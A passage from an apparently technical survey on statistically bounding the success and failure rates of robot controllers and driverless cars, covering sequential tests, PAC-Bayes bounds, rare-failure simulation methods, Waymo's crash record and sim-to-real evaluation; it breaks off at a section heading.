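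The left-hand side is the probability of getting at least as many successes as the controller did, if its success rate were only $\underline{p}$. With 38 successes in 50 trials, the observed success rate is 76 per cent and the 95 per cent lower bound is 64 per cent. The table gives upper bounds on the failure rate for higher observed success rates.

| Trials | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
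|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Bounding the rate at one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure, so very rare failures need other methods.

Many papers use approximate intervals instead. The simplest, the Wald interval, assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it runs from 100 per cent to 100 per cent, even though 20 trials cannot prove the controller perfect. The Wilson interval is much better. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), on robot controllers generated with the help of language models, uses it for series of ten trials, where seven successes give an interval from 40 to 89 per cent. The exact two-sided interval is wider, from 35 to 93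 per cent. As Vincent and colleagues note in their paper on simulated trials, the Wilson interval is not guaranteed to contain the true rate as often as its stated confidence level implies. If the true rate is just under 72.2 per cent, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for ten trials misses it about 7 per cent of the time. That does little harm in a research comparison, but a safety promise should use the exact bound.

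### Worst-case bounds for a pouring robot

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applied such bounds to behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning. At the time, papers on robots trained this way commonly reported an average over fewer than 50 trials and no bound.

In the main experiment, a robot arm was trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. It was then tested with other objects in view. When none of these was red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, giving a lower bound of 64.1 per cent on its success rate. When one was red, it succeeded in 4 of 50, mostly because it failed to grasp the cup, and the lower bound was 3.5 per cent. A user who needs a success rate of 60 per cent could therefore accept the robot in the first setting but not in the second.

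These bounds are slightly tighter than Clopper and Pearson's exact bounds, which would be 64.0 and 2.8 per cent. Because successes come in whole numbers, an exact bound is usually a little more cautious than the stated confidence requires. Vincent and colleagues remove this excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. For 38 successes in 50, the bound is then between 64.0 and 66.2 per cent, depending on the random number. On average this saves a few trials, but two engineers with identical data can report different bounds, and one who dislikes the first random number may be tempted to draw another. The version without the random number is safer for a promise that someone else has to audit.

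A success rate also does not show how narrowly each trial succeeded. For results on a continuous scale, such as the smallest gap between two cars, the same paper bounds the whole distribution. With 50 trials and 95 per cent confidence, the true share of runs below any threshold exceeds the observed share by at most about 17 percentage points. If 10 per cent of the test runs had less than 2 metres to spare, at most about 27 per cent of future runs will. The bound holds for all thresholds at once, so the engineer may choose one after seeing the data.

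To check the method, they computed 100 bounds for each of five simulated tasks, using 40 trials per bound, and compared them with the results of 1,000 further trials. Depending on the task, between 90 and 97 per cent of the bounds held, close to the promised 95 per cent given that each percentage comes from only 100 bounds.

They also compared two robot controllers, RT-2 and VC-1, by computing a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1. RT-2's lower bound was the higher of the two in all three settings, so RT-2 was better. This method also shows how good each controller is, but it can miss differences that a direct test would find. Haruki Nishimura and Masha Itkina, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on a series of direct tests that let the tester stop early.

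### Telling two controllers apart

Comparing two controllers takes far more trials than most people expect. Let the true success rates be $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$. The standard formula for the number of trials per controller is

$$n = \frac{\Bigl(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Bigr)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when none exists to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Success rates of 60 and 70 per cent then require 356 trials per controller. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of trials.

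Robotics papers typically use between 10 and 60 trials. If two controllers have true success rates of 60 and 70 per cent and each is run for 20 trials, the worse one does at least as well as the better one about three times in ten. With 50 trials each, the chance of a statistically significant difference is below one in five. Many published claims that one controller beats another by ten percentage points therefore rest on weak evidence.

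### Why stopping early breaks the bound

The bound assumes that the number of trials doesn't depend on the results. It is therefore invalid if a tester who can't run 356 trials checks the results as they come in and stops once they look good enough.

Suppose a controller succeeds exactly 80 per cent of the time, and a tester recomputes the 95 per cent lower bound after every trial, hoping to see it rise above 80. This can first happen at trial 14, if there have been no failures, and the probability of that is 4.4 per cent. A tester who had planned exactly 14 trials would have to stop there, whatever the result. One who carries on gets another chance at trial 22, if there has been only one failure, and further chances at trials 30 and 37. By trial 37 the probability of having reported a false bound is 9.8 per cent, nearly twice the 5 per cent that a 95 per cent bound allows. A tester who never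 gives up is certain to get a false bound eventually.

Adding trials to an inconclusive test causes the same problem. In their behaviour-cloning paper, Vincent and colleagues recommend that testers write down, before the first trial, the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions. They also warn against conditions that drift during testing, such as fading daylight.

### Tests that allow early stopping

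A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every trial because it accounts for all the checks in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP, which compares two controllers on success and failure. The tester first sets the maximum number of trials per controller, say 500, and the total risk of a false verdict, say 5 per cent. STEP spreads this risk evenly, so the total risk allowed so far rises by 0.01 percentage points with each trial.

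Before testing starts, a program calculates when the tester may stop. For a range of success rates, it assumes that both controllers have the same rate and computes the probability of every combination of success counts after each trial. It then marks as many combinations as it can as stopping points while keeping the probability of a false verdict within the limit allowed up to that trial. During the test, the tester only has to look up whether the current counts are a stopping point.

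In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel under two controllers, which succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of 50 trials each. STEP and two older sequential tests needed between 17 and 23 trials per controller to show which was better. The formula for a fixed number of trials gives 23 for a gap of this size, so the main advantage of the sequential tests is that the tester needn't know the gap beforehand. In another experiment, two publicly available controllers put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 per cent of trials, and all the tests were still inconclusive after 100 trials each. This was the right result, because the same formula gives nearly 500 trials per controller for a gap that small.

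Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to partial credit with a test called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the new controller. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_1$ for the new controller and $r_0$ for the old one, both between 0 and 1, the stake changes as follows:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr)$$

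Here $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stake at risk. The procedure sets it before each pair, based on earlier results. With $\xi = 0.5$, a success for the new controller alone multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a success for the old one alone halves it. If the new controller is no better, the stake is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new controller better as soon as the stake reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent. At $\xi = 0.5$, this takes at least eight successes for the new controller alone.

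This argument allows any number of looks at the data and any number of trials, but it makes a test more conservative. In the 2025 comparison, an older test built on the same principle was less likely than STEP to detect small differences within 500 trials.

Giving partial credit lets a test reach a conclusion in fewer trials because it distinguishes a robot that completes 90 per cent of a task from one that never moves. On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than tests of fixed size and up to 50 per cent fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. However, it compares average progress, and a controller that usually gets further may still finish the task less often, so testers who care about completed tasks should compare completion rates.

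### Picking the best of several

Trying many controllers and reporting the best one causes the same kind of error as looking at the results many times. Suppose ten controllers each succeed 85 per cent of the time, and each gets 20 trials. Each has a 3.9 per cent chance of a perfect score, which would give a lower bound of 86.1 per cent, above the true rate. There is a 33 per cent chance that at least one of the ten gets a perfect score, and the team will want to release that controller. The same error occurs when a team tests ten stages of a single training run and keeps the best.

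In their work on simulated trials, Vincent and colleagues point out that earlier papers had overlooked the correction needed when a team picks the best of several controllers. The simplest correction is to divide the accepted error by the number of candidates. If the accepted error is 5 per cent and there are ten controllers, each gets 0.5 per cent, and a perfect score in 20 trials gives a lower bound of 76.7 per cent on the success rate. Alternatively, the team can choose a winner and test it again in new trials, where the ordinary bound applies.

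To rank ten controllers completely, a tester has to compare 45 pairs, and dividing a 5 per cent error allowance equally among them leaves about 0.1 per cent for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient procedure. Once it has settled a pair, it reassigns that pair's share of the error to the undecided ones, and it directs new trials to the controllers whose comparisons need them. In the best case, it needed half as many physical trials as existing rigorous methods. Testers can use simulations to predict which pairs will be easy to separate, and a wrong prediction makes testing take longer but doesn't invalidate the ranking.

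### From training environments to new ones

The binomial bound applies to new environments if each trial used a fresh environment from the same distribution and the controller had not trained on any of them. Often a team has only one collection of environments, such as 1,000 room layouts, and wants to train on all of them. Training selects weights that do well in those layouts, so the results there overstate how well the controller will do in new ones, just as the results of the best of ten candidates overstate its success rate. Here the error can't be divided by the number of candidates, because the weights can vary continuously and so there are infinitely many.

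PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, replace the number of candidates with a measure of how far training has moved the controller. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, give the general inequality. For costs between 0 and 1, a standard version is

$$C(\rho) \;\le\; \hat C(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu) + \ln\bigl(2\sqrt N/\delta\bigr)}{2N}}$$

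The bound applies to a randomised controller, which draws its weights from a probability distribution $\rho$. Training produces this distribution, called the posterior. $C(\rho)$ is the controller's expected cost in a new environment, and $\hat C(\rho)$ is its average cost in the $N$ training environments. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, both are failure rates. The prior $\mu$ is another distribution over the weights, which the engineer must choose without using the training environments. The bound is wrong with probability at most $\delta$.

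The remaining term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)$, measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. It is zero if training changed nothing. Picking one of $K$ equally likely controllers gives a divergence of $\ln K$, so a divergence of 10 corresponds to a choice among about 22,000 candidates.

With 1,000 training environments, a divergence of 10, an error probability of 1 per cent and an observed cost of 0.10, the bound is

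$$0.10 + \sqrt{\frac{10 + 8.75}{2000}} \approx 0.10 + 0.097 \approx 0.20$$

The engineer has observed a 10 per cent failure rate and can promise, with 99 per cent confidence, that the rate won't exceed 20 per cent in new environments. Testing in another 1,000 environments with the same failure rate would lower the bound to about 12 per cent. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when fresh environments are scarce.

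Keeping the divergence down to 10 is difficult. In a network with 2,000 weights, about the size of the cruise controller, and with bell curves of equal width for the prior and posterior, the divergence is exactly 10 if training moves every weight by a tenth of a standard deviation. If every weight moves by a full standard deviation, the divergence is 1,000 and the bound rises to 0.81, which is almost useless. Engineers therefore choose the prior carefully, for example by training it on a separate set of environments, and train the posterior to minimise the whole right-hand side instead of the observed cost alone.

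Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues at Princeton did this for robots in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021). They treated each environment as one training example, like a single picture in the training set of an image classifier. They trained controllers in simulation to avoid obstacles and grasp objects, and they also flew a small drone through obstacle courses. They showed that the bounds can be informative for neural networks that act on depth images. If the training environments are simulated, however, the bound covers new simulated environments, and it applies to a physical robot only as far as the simulator is accurate.

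Some PAC-Bayes bounds for controllers cover only the environment where the controller trained. Zitouni and colleagues, for example, bound the expected reward over new runs in that environment, so a buyer can't use their result to predict how a robot will do in an unfamiliar building. Because steps within a run depend on each other, the bound includes the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. Their training program computes the bound periodically and uses it to guide learning.

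### Trials within tasks, tasks within a distribution

A company that puts a robot in a single warehouse needs to know the share of environments in which the controller reaches a required level of performance. Schnitzer and colleagues use this measure and show how to bound it from trials.

They draw $n$ environments, which they call tasks, at random and run $m$ trials in each. For each task, they use Clopper and Pearson's formula to compute a lower bound on the success rate, with a 0.01 per cent chance of error. They then count the tasks whose bound is below the required level. A second binomial calculation uses this count to bound the share of all tasks that reach the level, allowing for a few of the individual bounds being wrong.

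They used three sample sizes in most of their experiments, with an overall confidence of 99 per cent. The third column gives the share of tasks that their equation certifies in the best case, when every sampled task passes. The last column shows what that share would be if the true success rate of each sampled task were known exactly.

| Tasks | Trials per task | Certified share of tasks | With exact success rates |
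|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 300 | 88% | 95% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 93% | 98% |

With 100 trials per task and a required success rate of 90 per cent, a task passes only if no trial fails. With 1,000 trials, it can pass with about 65 failures.

Schnitzer and colleagues checked the bounds on a grid world with slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots and a navigation task, using ten million runs of each as a reference. The bounds never exceeded the share of tasks measured in those runs. The researchers report that the bounds were close to the measured share, especially where it was high, which is where a safety promise would require close bounds.

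All these trials were simulated. Two hundred tasks with 1,000 trials each make 200,000 trials, which would take a physical robot 139 days without a break at one minute per trial. One way to reduce this time is to combine a few physical trials with many simulated ones, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes.

A different promise requires only 200 trials instead of 200,000. If the robot runs once in each of 200 randomly drawn tasks and succeeds every time, the ordinary binomial bound gives a success rate of at least 97.7 per cent for one run in a new task, again with 99 per cent confidence. But this bound doesn't distinguish a robot that occasionally fails in every warehouse from one that always fails in 2 per cent of them. Running the robot several times in each task doesn't improve this simpler bound, because runs in the same task aren't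 independent evidence about new tasks.

### What the bounds do not cover

None of these bounds covers a changed distribution, and it is hard to guess which changes matter. In the simulated tests of the behaviour-cloning study, Vincent and colleagues changed the colours of objects and surroundings. Performance fell badly when the robot had to pick up a can or handle a square part, but changed little when it lifted a cube. A bound from the original colours would have been false for the first two tasks and roughly right for the third, and nobody could have told which from the original trials. They therefore ran new trials in the new conditions. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to reality to future work.

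The bounds also apply only to the controller that was tested. The two towel-folding controllers in the STEP experiment came from the same training run, one after 10,000 steps and the other after 80,000. Their average errors in copying recorded actions differed by about a sixth, but their success rates in trials were 56 and 92 per cent. Further training can also make a controller worse, so a bound computed before an update is not reliable afterwards. A new camera or a different sampling rate also changes the closed loop, even if the weights stay the same.

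Finally, a bound on a success rate does not determine the outcome of a single run. If a controller succeeds in at least 99 per cent of braking encounters, the next one may still fail, and the bound cannot be used to predict that failure or limit the severity of the crash. Ensuring that a particular encounter ends safely requires a behavioural guarantee or a safety filter whose assumptions hold on that road.

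## Rare failures and the limits of testing

A lower bound of 99 per cent on the success rate may be enough for a robot that pours ice, but it is far too weak when failures kill people. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless car five times as deadly would still have a 58 per cent chance of covering its first 10 million miles without a death. Driving that far without a death is therefore poor evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver.

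### Three divided by n

For $n$ trials without a failure, the previous section's 95 per cent upper bound $q$ on the failure rate solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives

$$n\,\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is almost exactly $-q$, so $q \approx 3/n$. The same rule applies to miles or hours if failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$. The chance of no failure in $n$ miles is then $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to about 5 per cent when $\lambda = 3/n$.

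In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to driverless cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company must drive them about 275 million miles ($3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. If one death occurs on the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

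Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. A count of $k$ deaths has a relative 95 per cent margin of error of about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$, so estimating the rate to within 20 per cent requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale.

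The website Driverless Future objects that this benchmark counts deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead lowers the human rate by about 8 per cent and lengthens the required drive accordingly. But a test fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The comparable human figure is therefore the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile, which is higher than the number of crashes per mile and shortens the drive again. Neither correction changes the order of magnitude of the required distance.

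### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems required to have a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate of at most one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or more than three centuries for a thousand copies running in parallel.

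Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts, one of which was to use reliability growth models. These models extrapolate how reliable the software has become from the failures that engineers find and repair during testing, but they too turned out to need excessive amounts of testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if even one failure in a thousand is common to both, the joint rate is a hundred times higher. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would require testing on the scale the shortcut was meant to avoid. Two neural networks trained on the same recordings probably share far more than one failure in a thousand.

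Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a perfect test. Suppose the tester starts from ignorance, in the sense that every failure rate $\lambda$ seems equally likely. After $t$ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives $\lambda$ the probability density $t\,e^{-\lambda t}$, and the chance of surviving another $s$ hours is

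$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

When $s = t$, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for $t$ hours without failure has an even chance of running for $t$ more. After a 1,000-hour test without failure, the chance of running another ten hours without failure is 99 per cent, but the chance of running another billion hours is one in a million.

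Assuming that every failure rate is equally likely is pessimistic, because it gives a rate between one and two failures an hour as much weight as a rate between zero and one. Nobody would put a system that fails more than once an hour on an aircraft. A tester who has evidence that such high rates are unlikely can reasonably expect better than even odds.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

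Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, lets a tester use earlier evidence without stating a belief about every possible failure rate. The tester states only one belief, such as a probability $\theta$ that the true rate is at most some low value $\varepsilon$. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

Suppose the aim is to show that the rate is no higher than $p$, which is larger than $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the good systems all have a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, and the bad ones are only just worse than $p$, which makes them as hard as possible to detect. After $n$ miles without a failure, the tester's confidence is then at least

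$$\frac{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-pn}}$$

The table applies this formula to Kalra and Paddock's problem, with $p$ the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ a tenth of it.

| Confidence before driving that the car is ten times as safe as a human | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
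| 90% | 76 million |

In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor whose group reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem this way says the approach is more realistic than considering mileage alone, because nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions first.

That is a fair point, but the result depends heavily on the developer's starting figure. After 76 million perfect miles, a developer who began at 90 per cent reaches 95 per cent, while a sceptic who began at 10 per cent reaches only 19. Choosing between those starting figures depends on the other evidence, such as proofs about a safety filter or the record of an earlier model, because the driving cannot show which was right. The same contributor points out that even these calculations assume that neither the car nor its surroundings change. They are still useful for exposing claims that would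 fail even under those ideal conditions.

### Making failures more frequent in simulation

A simulator can run far more trials than a test fleet, but estimating the rate of a rare failure still takes many runs. Suppose a controller fails in one simulated encounter in a million, and an engineer wants to estimate that rate with a relative error (the standard error divided by the rate) of 23 per cent. The relative error of a plain count is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ failures, so the engineer needs about 18.5 failures, or about 18.5 million runs.

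Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of condition $x$ in real traffic and $g(x)$ its density in the simulation, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failed runs}} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Suppose the strength of the lead car's braking follows a bell curve, and the controller fails whenever the braking is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a million encounters. The engineer moves the centre of the bell curve to that point, so that half of the test runs fail. Each failure gets a very small weight in the estimate, because such braking is much rarer on the road than in the tests. With about 100 runs, the estimated failure rate has a relative error of 23 per cent.

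But the engineer has to know where the failures are. If the controller also fails when the lead car brakes 4.75 standard deviations less than average, the true rate is two in a million. The shifted simulation would almost never produce such an encounter, so the estimate would stay at one in a million, and the engineer could not detect the mistake from the results.

Adaptive stress testing can help find the failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision avoidance system. It trains a second program, usually by reinforcement learning, to choose the disturbances in the simulation, such as gusts or another driver's braking. The program receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance, so it looks for the most probable way to make the controller fail. Engineers can study the resulting failure and repair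 it, or use it to decide where to centre an importance sampling distribution. The method doesn't give a failure rate, because the controller may fail in thousands of other ways.

Multilevel splitting estimates the rate itself, by dividing the way to a failure into steps. Physicists devised it around 1950 to estimate how many particles get through a radiation shield. For the cruise controller, the steps can be ever smaller gaps between the cars. The engineer simulates 1,000 encounters, and in 100 of them the gap falls below a first threshold. The program saves the state of the simulation at the moment each of these runs crossed the threshold, then starts ten new runs from each saved state, with fresh random events. About 100 of the new runs cross the next threshold, and so on until the sixth, which is the failure itself. If each step has a probability of 1 in 10, then

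$$p = 0.1^6 = 10^{-6}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \sqrt{6\times\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\times 1000}} = \sqrt{0.054} \approx 0.23$$

Six thousand runs thus achieve what 18.5 million plain runs would.

This ideal case assumes that the outcomes at each step are independent and that every saved state offers the same chance of reaching the next threshold. In practice, the later runs descend from a handful of early ones and resemble each other, so the true error is larger. The method also needs randomness throughout the run, since copies of a fully determined run would all end the same way. Above all, it needs failures to be preceded by warning signs that the thresholds can detect. A car that fails to see a pedestrian may keep perfect distances until the moment of impact, in which case the early thresholds would not pick out the run and splitting would save no computation.

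All these methods estimate how often the controller fails in the simulator. The rarer the failure, the more the estimate depends on details that nobody has measured well. If the real spread of braking strengths is 10 per cent wider than the simulated one, braking beyond the same limit is nearly eight times as frequent. If the simulator leaves out a fault that causes one failure in 100,000 encounters, an estimate of one in a million is too low by a factor of eleven, however many runs it is based on.

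*TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator of the same name, built to uncover unknown dangers. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles. By the paper's figures, that is about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The tests gave the software perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the figure excludes crashes that faulty perception would cause. The paper presents this as a demonstration that TeraSim can estimate crash rates, but confirming that would require comparing the estimate with Autoware's crash rate on real roads.

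### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven the most miles with driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
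|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that operators must file with the federal road safety agency, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. It also counts each vehicle involved in a crash, rather than each crash. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

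Police records miss many minor crashes, so for the any-injury comparison Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported. This raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, but the number of injury crashes avoided would fall from the 841 that Waymo announced in September 2026 to roughly 510. Waymo does not apply this correction to the other two comparisons.

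The estimated reduction in serious injuries is based on few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. A count of three is compatible with a true average of up to about nine, so the reduction is at least 85 per cent if the benchmark is right. The evidence for single cities can be much weaker. Atlanta has had no such crash, but only two were expected there, and human drivers would have had none about one time in seven.

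The difference is also statistically significant for crashes that injure pedestrians (93 per cent fewer), cyclists (86 per cent) and motorcyclists (82 per cent). Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96 per cent below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48 per cent below it. Airbag deployments in head-on crashes (9 against a predicted 13) do not differ significantly from the benchmark.

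Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers used the same approach on fewer miles. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their 2025 study found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

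### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). That is 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal data. The institute also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The analysis is independent but relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage data.

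Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports a human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 crashes instead of 64, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that a few dozen crashes are too few to compare with 24 million human ones, but the size of the human sample hardly matters. The objection is stronger for single cities. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the institute estimated its crash rate at 4 per cent above the human rate.

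The choice of roads and drivers is a more serious limitation. Half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. Jacobs points out that slower streets probably make crashes less severe, and that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The results therefore don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. They also don't apply to freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

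Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes above a fixed severity threshold involving several driverless operators, mostly Waymo. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes by human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures measure the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty seats also can't explain the drop in pedestrian injuries. Empty cars therefore probably exaggerate the benefit somewhat, but they do not account for most of it.

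A lower total can also hide risks that people find unacceptable. Phil Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, mentions negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. Waymo's figures show no transfer of risk to pedestrians or cyclists, but they do not include cases where a car runs a red light on an empty street.

### What remains unknown about deaths

Waymo includes deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category and publishes no separate comparison, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The rule of three supports this. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. After one fatal crash, the upper bound on the fatality rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the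 human rate. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads.

The safer the cars are, the fewer miles it takes to show that they are safer than human drivers. Driving 435 million miles with at most one fatal crash would be enough, and cars with a true death rate 90 per cent below the human rate would have a better than 90 per cent chance of doing that. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach 435 million by the middle of 2027. If the true rate is only half the human rate, the cars would have to drive nearly 2 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing any improvement.

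Both estimates treat the fleet as one unchanging controller, but Waymo's record combines many versions of its software and hardware. A new version with a rare, deadly fault would add few deaths to the total at first, and the good record of earlier versions would hide them.

Waymo also cites a simulation study of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it took the place of the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. This suggests the cars would prevent many deaths that human drivers cause. But the study was based on crashes that humans had, so it could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

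## Predicting performance in environments not yet tried

A bound from trials holds only for the distribution of environments from which the trials were drawn. A company that has tested a robot arm in its laboratory has no bound for a customer's kitchen, and testing there may be slow, expensive or dangerous. The company can still predict how the robot will perform there by running the controller in a substitute for the kitchen, such as a physics simulator, a video model or a set of edited photographs. No substitute behaves exactly like the real kitchen, so a controller's results in simulation can differ from its results on the real system. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

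Most of the evidence below comes from camera-guided robot arms that move objects on a table. This is a demanding test because the result often depends on a few millimetres of contact between gripper and object.

### Matching a simulator to a real robot

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two widely used robot test set-ups. SIMPLER was meant to show which of two controllers would be better on the real robot, not to replicate the set-ups exactly.

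They matched the simulated arm's movements to the real arm's by replaying recorded commands from the real robot in the simulator and comparing the paths of the two grippers. A search program then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the paths agreed as closely as possible. With settings copied from the real robot, the simulated arm missed a drinks can that the real one had picked up, but it picked up the can after the adjustment.

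To match the appearance, they placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, projected photographed textures onto the objects and recoloured the arm. Matching only part of the scene can be worse than matching nothing. In a task with drawers, real and simulated success rates differed by 27 percentage points with no matching, 33 points with realistic drawers and a realistic arm in front of an unmatched background, and 14 points with everything matched.

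Mass and friction were rough estimates, some based on typical material densities. Varying these values within plausible limits changed success rates by up to 15 per cent, but the simulator still ranked the controllers well.

### What correlation and ranking error measure

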